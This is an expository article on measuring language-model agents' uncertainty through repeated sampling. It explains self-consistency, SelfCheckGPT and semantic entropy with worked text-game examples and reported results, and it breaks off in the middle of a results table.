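# Self-consistency and semantic entropy as signals of unreliable beliefs in language-model agents

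## What does it mean to measure an agent's uncertainty by asking it several times?

Self-consistency and semantic entropy are ways of judging a language model's answer by having the model answer the same question several times. Both count the answer as reliable if nearly all the responses agree and as doubtful if they vary widely. Researchers developed these methods mostly for factual questions and reasoning problems, where the model receives one question and gives one answer. Language models now also work as agents, which act over many steps in an environment, such as a website, a customer database or a game, and read the result of each action before choosing the next. An agent can be wrong about its environment, and repeated questioning is an obvious way to look for such mistakes. This use is little explored, since most research on the uncertainty of language models still centres on single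 questions, as *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out.

### The key and the chest

Text games are an example small enough to follow in full. A program describes rooms and objects in words, and the player types commands like "open drawer". *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) presents software that generates such games, with locked containers, keys to fit them and an exact record of where everything is.

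Suppose an agent playing such a game opens a kitchen drawer, sees a red key, leaves it there, and then finds a locked chest in the bedroom. It now believes that the key is in the drawer and that the key opens the chest. To examine the first belief, an observer can stop the game and ask the agent ten times where the key is. If the agent says the drawer seven times, the shelf twice and the table once, the most common answer has a vote share of 0.7, which can serve as a confidence score.

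### Why the same input gives different answers

A language model produces text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. At each position it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats this. The resulting probabilities of all possible answers for a given input are the model's output distribution, and a sample is one answer drawn at random from it.

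A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. The software divides each score by the temperature *T*, making a token's probability proportional to exp(score/*T*). If "drawer" and "shelf" are the only two candidates and "drawer" scores one point higher, its probability is 73% at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the token with the highest score. A vote share therefore depends on the temperature as well as on the model and the question, and a share of 0.9 at a low temperature is weaker evidence of confidence than the same share at a high one.

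Even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers in practice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a Qwen model produced 80 different texts when sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The texts differed because computers round decimal numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly alters the sum, and that order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. With the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. The original texts first diverged at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A method that counted these compatible answers as conflicting would report uncertainty where there is hardly any.

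Users of some current models cannot choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Sonnet 5*, a request that sets it returns an error, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1.0 as the only allowed value. Anyone who samples these models has to accept the spread of answers that the provider's settings produce.

The argument that variation among an agent's answers can signal a false one rests on one kind of error, in which the model makes something up for no particular reason and a new random draw yields a different invention. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, from the University of Oxford machine-learning group OATML, calls this confabulation. When nothing in the model's training or input settles the answer, probability spreads over many candidates and the samples differ. The samples tend to agree when something does settle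 it, even if the answer is false, and OATML warns that semantic entropy will not catch errors instilled by training.

### What counts as a belief

An agent's belief is what it answers, reports or acts on when a fact about its environment is in question. This definition is operational and makes no claim about inner experience. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly characterises beliefs by their role in guiding a model's behaviour. Whether "belief" is a useful description is partly an empirical question. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a single number from a model's outputs, interpreted it as a degree of belief, and tested whether it could be used to predict the model's responses to new prompts. They conclude that belief is a useful description of highly capable models. This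 matters for sampling because if an answer to one question predicted nothing about the model's other responses, a vote share would describe only that question and its wording.

An agent can still act against the beliefs it reports. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the model gpt-oss-20b navigate a grid, drawn in text, with a key, a locked door and a goal. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved in that direction anyway. Three cases are too few to show how often this happens. For a broader estimate, they decoded beliefs from the model's internal activity, inferred from its choices how much it valued each position, and computed how much value each action lost compared with the best action under the decoded belief. Over 3,194 decisions, the average loss fell from 0.467 before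 the model reasoned to 0.268 after. These figures are rough, since the inferred values predicted only 45% of new actions even after reasoning, with four actions to choose from. But they are reason enough to distinguish between asking the agent ten times where the key is and sampling its next move ten times to see where it goes to look.

An agent's beliefs about an environment can also concern either its state or its rules. A state belief is about how things are now, such as that the key is in the drawer or the chest is locked. A rule belief is about how the environment responds to actions, such as that the red key opens the chest. This distinction follows the usual mathematical description of such games, set out by Côté and colleagues, which separates the set of possible states from the probability of moving from one state to another after a given command. Looking in the drawer settles whether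 the key is there, at least for the moment, but the agent has to try the key to learn whether it opens the chest. Either kind can become an outdated belief, one that was true when the agent formed it but is now false. Another character may move the key to the shelf, or the game may change the lock so that only a blue key fits.

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, tested both sorts of belief by quizzing agents after they had played text games. There were 30 games and 1,967 questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, since superseded, scored 62.5% on where objects were, which is a state, and 43.5% on which key fitted which lock, which is a rule. It scored only 35.9% on hidden properties such as whether a box was locked. Those are also states, so rules were not always harder than states. Questions may have been harder when the agent had to try something to learn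 the answer. Success at the task also doesn't show that an agent's beliefs are correct. GPT-5.1 completed 69% of its tasks and answered 50% of the quiz correctly, while Qwen3-32B, with its full record of play in view, completed 34% and answered 59% correctly.

### The agent loop

Most agents work in a loop like the one *ReAct* (2022) introduced. The model writes a thought, issues an action and receives an observation, and the software appends all three to the text that the model reads at the next step. This text is the agent's history, and it contains the agent's instructions, observations, tool results and earlier outputs. In the game, the history contains the description of the open drawer and, a few lines further down, perhaps the agent's own remark that it can fetch the red key later. Both affect every answer that follows.

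An agent's history reveals only part of its environment. In Oh and colleagues' formal definition of an agent system, the agent can see the whole log of past interaction but only part of the underlying database's state, through tool calls. This condition is called partial observability. In a game, a player in the bedroom cannot see into a kitchen drawer, and a player who sees a chest may not know whether it is locked. Some observations are ambiguous even about what has just happened. In an example from Côté and colleagues, the game may respond "taken" whether the player picked up a blue key or a red apple. The agent has to use its history to fill such gaps with state beliefs.

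"Asking several times" can mean two things. An observer can freeze the agent's history and draw several answers from it, which examines a belief at one moment. Or the observer can repeat the whole task several times and compare these complete runs. Different runs produce different histories, so two runs may disagree because the agent saw different things.

When the history is frozen, the point at which it is frozen also matters. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose an action immediately. The action it eventually took had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. In half of the decisions, the preferred action stopped changing before the midpoint. Samples drawn after the reasoning is finished will therefore mostly agree, because they all inherit the same conclusion, whereas samples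 that each reason from the beginning can differ.

### Missing evidence and randomness in the world

Disagreement among samples can reflect epistemic uncertainty, a gap in the agent's knowledge that more evidence would close. It can also reflect aleatoric uncertainty, randomness or ambiguity in the situation itself that remains however much the agent learns. The seven-two-one split over the key is epistemic, because opening the drawer would resolve it. An example of aleatoric uncertainty is the game command "go up", mentioned by Côté and colleagues, which succeeds 75% of the time and otherwise sends the player back to an earlier room. When asked what will happen next, an agent that knows this rule perfectly might predict success in about three samples out of four. Its vote share would then be about 0.75 even though its belief about the rule is correct. An observer can avoid some false alarms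 of this kind by asking for the chance of success instead, since the agent should then say 75% every time.

Samples alone don't show whether a model's uncertainty comes from randomness or from missing knowledge. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, using a standard formula. For a collection of models that all fit the data, total uncertainty equals the average uncertainty within each model plus a term for how much the models disagree, which is the epistemic part. A deployed language model is a collection of one, so the disagreement term is zero and the formula counts all of the model's uncertainty as randomness, even when the model lacks a fact.

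*Position* (2025) argues that the division does not fit interactive systems, where the task may be unclear at the start and the agent can ask the user about it. Lin and colleagues add that the boundary blurs when a tool is unreliable, because each reply is noisy but repeating the query reduces the noise. The division is still useful in the example of the key in the drawer, because it identifies which doubts a walk to the kitchen could resolve.

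### Ranking and calibration

There are two standard ways to judge a confidence score. The first, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), considers only how the score ranks answers. It is the probability that the score ranks a random error as more uncertain than a random correct answer. Suppose the agent answers five questions about the game. Its three correct answers have vote shares of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6, and its two errors have 0.7 and 0.4, which gives six pairs of one error and one correct answer. The error at 0.4 is below all three correct answers and the error at 0.7 is below two of them, so five of the six pairs are ordered correctly and the AUROC is 0.83. Tied pairs count as half correct. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and chance gives 0.5.

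A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the share of correct answers at every value, so that 70% of answers with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. It is computed by grouping answers into bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

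A confidence score can do well on AUROC and badly on calibration, or the reverse. Suppose five of ten answers are correct with a vote share of 1.0, and five are wrong with a vote share of 0.9. Every error ranks below every correct answer, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. But the calibration error is 0.45, because the answers at 0.9 should be right nine times in ten and are never right. If all ten answers instead had a confidence of 0.5, calibration would be perfect because half of them are correct, but the AUROC would drop to 0.5 because the score would no longer separate correct answers from wrong ones. Lin and colleagues use such a constant score to show that calibration alone does not make a confidence estimate informative.

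*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) notes that high accuracy does not guarantee calibration. If a model gives the right answer in exactly six of ten samples on every question, the majority answer is always right, but its vote share is only 60%. Across four datasets of open-ended questions, the paper also found that base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, are remarkably well calibrated when confidence is measured as the share of sampled answers that have the same meaning.

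The right measure depends on the decision. An agent with time to verify only one of its beliefs needs a good ranking to find the least reliable one. An agent deciding whether to verify a particular belief needs calibrated numbers. If walking back to the drawer takes four moves and acting on a false belief wastes twenty, the walk is worthwhile once the chance of error exceeds one in five. The agent can treat a vote share of 0.7 as a 30% chance of error, and so make the walk, only if such answers are wrong about 30% of the time. Semantic entropy is not a probability, so *BaseCal* (2026) had to rescale it to run from 0 to 1 before computing a calibration error. AUROC needs no such conversion because it depends only on the order of the scores, which rescaling doesn't change.

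Calibrated confidence at each step of an agent's run does not guarantee calibrated confidence for the whole run. Lin and colleagues construct a case in which a single coin toss decides whether two steps both succeed or both fail. A confidence of 0.5 is right for each step, but multiplying the two gives 0.25 for the run, which succeeds half the time.

### Three methods and one question

Self-consistency samples several paths of reasoning and takes the most common final answer, whose share of the samples can serve as a confidence score. SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence of an answer by how well further samples support it. Semantic entropy groups samples that mean the same thing and measures how widely the samples spread across the groups.

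All three treat agreement as a sign of correctness, but the evidence for this comes mainly from questions whose answers do not depend on what an agent has seen or done. This leaves open whether agreement also signals a correct belief about an environment. In the game, the question is how much more likely the key is to be in the drawer when all ten samples give that location than when only seven do.

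## How do the three methods turn repeated answers into a score?

Suppose an observer freezes the agent's history in the text game and asks ten times where the red key is. The agent places it in the drawer in six samples, on the shelf in three and on the table in one. All three methods can turn this 6-3-1 split into a number. They differ in what counts as agreement between two answers, and in whether the number describes one answer or the whole question.

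### Counting final answers

Self-consistency was first used to make a model's answers more accurate. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) builds on chain-of-thought prompting, in which worked examples in the prompt lead the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The usual practice was to generate one solution by taking the most likely token at each step. Wang and colleagues instead sampled 40 solutions to each problem and chose the most common final answer. A simple program extracted the final answer from each solution, which for arithmetic was the first number after "The answer is", and ignored the reasoning.

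Let a₁, …, aₘ be the extracted answers. The method picks the answer *a* with the largest count Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), where 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The vote share is that count divided by *m*.

In one of their problems, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. When Google's PaLM model chose the most likely token at each step, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, one by computing 60 − 20 − 15 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. The vote fails when many lines of reasoning contain the same mistake.

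Weighting each vote by the probability that the model gave to the whole solution, corrected for the solution's length, made almost no difference on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. PaLM got 74.1% right with these weights and 74.4% when each vote counted equally. The weights were nearly equal, so they hardly changed the vote. This is convenient for anyone who can see a model's text but not its probabilities.

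Wang and colleagues also noticed that accuracy on GSM8K rose with the share of samples that agreed with the winning answer, and they suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence. In the game, "drawer" wins with a vote share of 0.6. The count works only if a program can tell that two answers are the same, as it can with numbers or multiple-choice letters. The observer can nearly meet this condition by asking the agent for a one-word location. Wang and colleagues pointed out that open-ended text would need another way to test whether two answers agree.

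### Checking one answer against the others

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) designed *SelfCheckGPT* to check whole paragraphs, which almost never match word for word. The model first writes a main answer, then produces further samples for the same prompt. In their experiments, they generated the main answer at temperature 0 and 20 further samples at temperature 1. Each sentence of the main answer gets a score for how poorly the further samples support it, normally from 0 (full support) to 1 (no support). The researchers tried five ways to measure support.

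The text-similarity variant uses BERTScore, which compares two texts through a language model's numerical representation of their words. For each sample, the software finds the sentence most similar to the one being checked. It averages these highest similarities across the samples and subtracts the average from 1. Conflicting sentences may still be rated as similar if they share most of their words, as "the key is in the drawer" and "the key is on the shelf" do.

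The question-answering variant has one model write multiple-choice questions about the sentence. A second model answers each question using the main answer and then using each sample, and the score rises with the number of mismatches. The n-gram variant builds a simple language model from word counts in the samples and the main answer, then scores the sentence by how improbable its words are. This score has no upper limit. The version that worked best considered only the least probable word, so a name that appeared once in 20 samples was enough to give the sentence a high score. *SelfCheck-Eval* describes a later word-count check that also counts near-synonyms.

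The entailment variant uses a natural language inference model, which is trained to judge whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. If the model's raw scores for entailment and contradiction are *zₑ* and *z_c*, the probability of contradiction is exp(*z_c*) / (exp(*zₑ*) + exp(*z_c*)). The sentence's score is the average of this probability over the samples. The prompting variant asks a language model, one sample at a time, whether the sample supports the sentence. Yes counts as 0, no as 1 and any other answer as 0.5, and the score is the average of these values. Prompting did best in Manakul and colleagues' tests, but entailment came close and needed less computation.

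In the game, if the main answer is "The key is in the drawer" and the ten answers serve as the further samples, six support it and four contradict it. With a judge that makes no mistakes, the prompting variant therefore gives it a score of 0.4. If the main answer were "The key is on the shelf", the same samples would give 0.7. In longer texts, a sentence can score high without being contradicted, because a sample that never mentions the key doesn't support the sentence either, and the prompting variant counts it the same way as a contradiction.

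### Grouping answers by meaning

Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over a set of possibilities. It equals −Σ *p* ln *p*, summed over the possibilities, and the natural logarithm makes its unit the nat. The entropy is 0 if one possibility is certain and ln *n* if *n* possibilities are equally likely. Applying the formula directly to texts gives misleading results, because different texts can mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates this with a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" at probability 0.5, "It's Paris" at 0.4 and "London" at 0.1. The entropy of the three texts is 0.94 nats. Merging the two that mean the same thing leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and reduces the entropy to 0.33 nats.

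Semantic entropy therefore needs a rule for when two answers mean the same thing. This rule is an equivalence relation, which means that every answer is equivalent to itself, equivalence holds in both directions, and if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Such a relation divides the answers into groups that do not overlap. Kuhn and colleagues count two answers as equivalent if each entails the other, given the question. The question is needed because a one-word answer such as "Paris" entails nothing by itself.

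The software takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing group. If the two entail each other, the answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one. In the game, "In the drawer" starts a group, "The key is in the drawer" joins it and "On the shelf" starts another. Ten answers require at most 45 comparisons. Kuhn and colleagues made the comparisons with DeBERTa, a small model trained for entailment. OATML preferred GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers in the revised version of the method, published in *Nature* in 2024.

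The full formula uses the model's own probabilities. The probability of a text *s* given the input *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The probability of a group *c* is the sum over all texts with that meaning, P(*c* | *x*) = Σ P(*s* | *x*), and the semantic entropy is

SE(*x*) = −Σ P(*c* | *x*) ln P(*c* | *x*),

where the sum runs over the groups.

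Nobody can list every text a model might write, so in practice the sums cover only the samples. Longer texts also tend to get lower probabilities, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. OATML correct for this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them. The corrected values no longer sum to 1, so the software divides each group's sum by the total for all groups. For example, if the corrected value is 0.5 for each of the six drawer answers, 0.4 for each of the three shelf answers and 0.3 for the table answer, the group sums are 3.0, 1.2 and 0.3. Dividing them by their total of 4.5 gives 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07, and the entropy is 0.80 nats.

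The discrete version needs only counts. It takes the fraction of samples in each group as that group's probability, so for the 6-3-1 split

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats.

OATML found that the two versions performed about equally well, so the method also works on models whose probabilities are hidden. But scores from different papers are not always comparable. Kuhn and colleagues estimated the entropy as the plain average of −ln P over the groups, which gives a rare meaning as much weight as a common one. For three groups with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, that average is 1.34 nats.

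### The same ten answers, scored three ways

The table gives the three scores for several ways ten answers might divide. The SelfCheckGPT column assumes that the main answer is the most common one, or tied for most common, and that the judge makes no mistakes.

| Split of ten answers | Vote share | SelfCheckGPT score (prompting) | Discrete semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
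| 6-4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 6-3-1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| 6-1-1-1-1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.23 |
| 5-5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| ten different answers | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.30 |

For a single fact, the SelfCheckGPT score of the majority answer is 1 minus the vote share. Semantic entropy also depends on how the minority answers divide, so it can rank the uncertainty of two questions in the opposite order from vote share. For example, ten answers split 5-5 between two places have a lower vote share than ten answers split 6-1-1-1-1, which suggests more uncertainty, but they also have lower entropy, which suggests less.

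The right order depends on the purpose. Vote share estimates how often the model would repeat its most common answer, which may be all an observer needs to decide whether to trust that answer. An observer who has to search for the key cares about the number of places to look, which entropy reflects better. Semantic entropy is also calculated for the question rather than for any one answer, so it is 0.90 nats whether the agent acts on "drawer" or on "table".

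### Splitting a long text into claims

Grouping by meaning works best for answers that make a single claim. Two paragraphs may agree on some claims and differ on others. Regenerating each sentence does not solve this. OATML found that one new version of a sentence in a biography might be about the person's family and another about their profession, so the variation reflected the order of topics rather than doubt about the facts.

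One method turns each claim in a text into questions. A language model first lists the factual claims. Given each claim and the text leading up to it, the model then writes six questions that the claim could answer. The questions must not give away the answer or be answerable with yes or no. The original model answers each question three times in as few words as possible. The software computes the discrete semantic entropy over those three answers plus the original claim. The claim's score is the average entropy over the six questions. If more than half of the answers to a question contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the software assigns that question the highest possible entropy.

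OATML applied this method to 21 biographies written by GPT-4, which contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. At 18 new answers per claim, this required 2,700 answers, plus the calls used to write the questions and compare the answers.

Most of the procedure's errors came from poorly targeted questions. Suppose the agent in the game reports that the red key is in the kitchen drawer and that it opens the bedroom chest. "Where is the red key?" is a good question for checking the first claim. "What is in the kitchen drawer?" is a poor one if the drawer also holds a spoon and a candle, because the agent could give several true answers even if it has no doubt about where the key is.

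### What ten samples miss

A small sample can miss answers that the model sometimes gives. If the model gives an answer with probability 0.1, ten samples will all miss it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and it takes 29 samples to bring that below 5%. The vote share is also imprecise. If six of ten answers match, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying probability runs from about 0.31 to 0.83. Even if all ten match, the model may still give other answers fairly often, since an answer with probability 0.74 will come up ten times in a row about 5% of the time.

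The discrete estimate of entropy tends to be too low because meanings that never appear in the sampled answers add nothing to the sum. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, confirmed this with five models and four sets of questions, using the likelihood-weighted entropy of 100 samples as a stand-in for the true value. To correct the error, they borrowed a method ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey missed from the number it recorded exactly once.

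The ecological method starts with the Good-Turing estimate of coverage, 1 − *f₁*/*n*, where *n* is the number of samples and *f₁* the number of meanings that appeared once. In the 6-3-1 split, only "table" appeared once, so the estimated coverage is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. The Chao-Shen formula multiplies each group's fraction by the coverage, which gives 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09. It then divides each group's contribution to the entropy by the probability that a meaning of that frequency appears at least once in ten samples. This leaves the contribution of "drawer" almost unchanged and raises that of "table" by more than half. The corrected entropy is about 1.06 nats, up from 0.90.

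McCabe and colleagues combined this with a second estimate of the number of meanings, taken from the entailment scores between answers. Their hybrid had a lower average squared error than the plain count or the ordinary Chao-Shen formula in all 20 combinations of model and question set. With Gemma-2 9B on biomedical questions, the error fell from 1.64 for the plain count to 0.78. *SENECA* (2026) presents another estimator for samples of about this size and reports that it was more accurate than existing ones across 72 simulated distributions.

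None of these corrections helps when all ten answers agree, because the sample then contains no evidence of a missing alternative. The observer can only draw more samples. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates a probability distribution for the unknown entropy and uses the width of that distribution to decide how many samples each question needs.

Small samples matter less when the scores are used only to rank answers, but the shortfall is larger for questions with many rare answers, so some pairs are still ranked in the wrong order. Ten samples became the usual number because more add little. Wang and colleagues got most of their improvement from five or ten reasoning paths. In Manakul and colleagues' tests, cutting the samples from 20 to 4 lowered the correlation between the prompting score and human judgements of whole passages only from 0.78 to 0.76.

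### How temperature changes the scores

Temperature affects the entropy, as it does the vote share. Suppose a single token determines the location, and the model gives drawer, shelf and table probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. These become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at temperature 2. The entropy rises from 0.59 nats at temperature 0.5 to 0.90 at temperature 1 and 1.04 at temperature 2, though the model and its history are the same. A rule such as "check the drawer if the entropy exceeds 0.8" therefore makes sense only at the temperature where it was tuned.

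Rankings are less sensitive, because changing the temperature tends to move all questions' scores in the same direction. Kuhn and colleagues found the best AUROC at an intermediate temperature of 0.5, where the samples were varied enough to reveal alternatives and still fairly accurate. OATML later sampled at 1 and did not find the method particularly sensitive to such choices. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) varied the temperature from 0.3 to 1.2. At higher temperatures, fewer questions generally had all their answers in one group, but detection did not consistently improve. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), a small Llama model answered trivia questions at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The AUROC of semantic entropy stayed between 0.82 and 0.83, while that of SelfCheckGPT rose from 0.84 to 0.87.

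Errors can also be harder to spot at a low temperature. *HACK* (2025) reports that more of Mistral models' false answers appeared certain at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

Temperature can also affect the two versions of semantic entropy differently. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), widely used software for running models typically reports token probabilities at temperature 1, even when it samples the tokens at another temperature. If someone samples at 0.5 and uses those probabilities in the likelihood-weighted formula, the answers come from one distribution and their weights from another. The discrete version avoids this mismatch because it only counts the sampled answers.

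### When the grouping goes wrong

Semantic entropy is accurate only if the answers are grouped correctly. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between splitting answers that mean the same thing, which inflates disagreement, and merging answers that differ, which hides it. If the entailment model wrongly separates one of the six drawer answers from the rest, the split becomes 5-3-1-1 and the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.17 nats. If it merges the drawer and shelf answers, the split becomes 9-1 and the entropy drops to 0.33 nats.

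Mistakes in grouping answers by meaning are fairly rare when the answers are short and factual. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand and found their entailment model 92.7% accurate on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. An audit in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found 94% accuracy, and most of the errors were refusals that meant the same thing but were put in separate groups.

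Grouping answers by meaning does not always work better than comparing strings. *Anchor and Check* (2026) replaced exact matching of short answers with a small entailment model on two sets of trivia and search questions. This lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 1.1 to 2.6 points out of 100. Of 200 answer pairs that the entailment model had merged, 8% were clearly wrong merges.

Extra detail is a common cause of false splits. "In the kitchen drawer" entails "in the kitchen", but not the reverse, so the two answers go into separate groups even though they are compatible. OATML give a real case in which the method flagged a question about the launch of a television service as uncertain because some answers gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and others only the year. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) reports a similar problem when a model was asked for the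 capital of Australia. Several samples correctly named Canberra but added invented facts about it, and the entropy was near its maximum. The paper fixed this by extracting a short answer before the comparison, much as Wang and colleagues had done with numbers.

A more tolerant rule makes the result depend on the order of the answers. For the claims in long texts, OATML counted two answers as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. "In the kitchen" then matches both "in the kitchen drawer" and "on the kitchen shelf", although those two contradict each other, so the rule is not an equivalence relation. If "in the kitchen" comes first, all three answers join its group and the entropy is 0, but if "in the kitchen drawer" comes first, "on the kitchen shelf" gets its own group.

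Entailment models can also fail outright on text unlike their training data. *Functional Entropy* (2026) tried one on computer programs, and for more than 80% of Python and SQL tasks, the model put all the programs for the task into one group. The scores hardly varied and predicted correctness little better than chance. Grouping the programs by their behaviour worked better, so the problem was the equivalence relation, not the entropy formula.

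### Degrees of similarity

Hard groups treat two answers as either the same or different. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses degrees of similarity instead. The method uses entailment scores to build a matrix, or table, of the similarity between every pair of answers, then rescales it so that its diagonal sums to 1. The uncertainty is the matrix's von Neumann entropy, a measure from quantum physics equal to −Σ *λ* ln *λ*, where the *λ* are the matrix's eigenvalues. Eigenvalues are numbers that summarise how much independent variation the matrix contains.

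For example, suppose half of the answers are "top drawer" and half are "bottom drawer", and the similarity between the two is *s*. The nonzero eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. If *s* is 0, the entropy is 0.69 nats, the same as semantic entropy for two equal groups. If *s* is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.33 nats. If *s* is 1, the entropy is 0. Nikitin and colleagues proved that their measure includes semantic entropy as a special case. In the 6-3-1 example, setting the similarity to 1 within groups and 0 between them gives eigenvalues of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an entropy of 0.90 nats, the same as semantic entropy.

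Scoring the answers takes negligible computation compared with generating them. But someone has to choose how to measure similarity, and the right measure depends on what the answer is for. For example, "top drawer" and "bottom drawer" are close in meaning, but an agent that opens the wrong one won't get the key.

### Estimating the spread from a single pass

All of these methods multiply the computation needed for an answer. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) put the increase at five to ten times and looked for a way to avoid it. Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token in the text. Kossen and colleagues trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict from one hidden state whether the semantic entropy of a question would be high or low.

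The probe's training labels come from ten samples per question, drawn at temperature 1. Each question is labelled high or low according to the discrete semantic entropy of its samples, using the threshold that best divides the scores into two clusters. Training therefore doesn't require labels for which answers are correct. Once trained, the probe takes a hidden state from near the end of a single answer, or from the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. Its AUROC for telling high from low entropy was between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model, the questions and the layer. Some of the highest values probably came from an easy cue. One question set contained many yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for answers with different meanings, so the probe may only have recognised the type of question.

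Another test makes it less likely that the probe relies only on such cues. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B trivia questions with and without a passage that contained the answer. The passage raised the model's accuracy from 26% to 78% and reduced its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although it had been trained only on questions without passages.

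Probes were worse than full sampling at detecting wrong answers, and they require access to a model's hidden states, which commercial providers generally do not offer. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the semantic entropy is 0, so a probe trained to predict semantic entropy learns to label that question as certain. The hidden state may still contain signs of uncertainty that do not appear in the samples. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a small Qwen model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result, while its hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

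## How well do they detect errors in factual question answering?

Researchers usually test these methods on questions with known answers. They score the model's uncertainty on each question, grade its answer, and check whether wrong answers get higher uncertainty scores. Disagreement among sampled answers is a useful warning of errors when a question has one short, correct answer, though it misses many errors. It works much less well when several answers are correct.

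### Voting on reasoning problems

The earliest evidence is indirect, because Wang and colleagues were trying to make models more accurate rather than detect their errors. They tested self-consistency on four models, the largest of which was PaLM, and compared it with a single solution that each model wrote by choosing the most likely token at each step. Choosing the most common answer from 40 samples raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K and from 35.8% to 48.3% on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. Accuracy rose less on commonsense questions, from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions take several steps of reasoning, and from 79.0% to 80.7% on CommonsenseQA. On HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that PaLM had to answer from memory, it rose from 28.9% to 33.8%.

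These gains show that many of the mistakes were unstable. A vote can correct a wrong answer only if the right one is more common among the samples than any single wrong one. So on at least 17.9% of the GSM8K problems, PaLM's single solution was wrong but the right answer won the vote. A wrong answer still won on about a quarter of the problems. Voting also cannot find an answer that the model never gives. UL2, the smallest of the four models, scored zero both before and after voting when asked to join the last letters of four words.

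Wang and colleagues also tested whether varying the order of the worked examples in the prompt would do as well as random sampling. They used 40 different orders, took the most likely solution for each, and counted votes across the 40 solutions. On GSM8K this raised the accuracy of LaMDA, another Google model, from 17.1% to 19.2%, while 40 random samples raised it to 27.7%. Their evidence that vote share itself indicates confidence was more limited, since it came only from the link with accuracy on GSM8K mentioned earlier.

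### Generated biographies

To test error detection, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and had annotators label all 1,908 sentences. The annotators judged 27% of the sentences accurate, 33% partly false, and 40% completely invented.

The researchers measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are false, averaged over all thresholds. Unlike with AUROC, the result that random scoring would get depends on how common errors are. Here it is 73 out of 100, because 73% of the sentences contained something false. The table compares the prompting variant of SelfCheckGPT, which used 20 samples, with the best score from GPT-3's own token probabilities.

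| Task | Chance | Token probabilities | SelfCheckGPT (prompting) |
|---|---|---|---|
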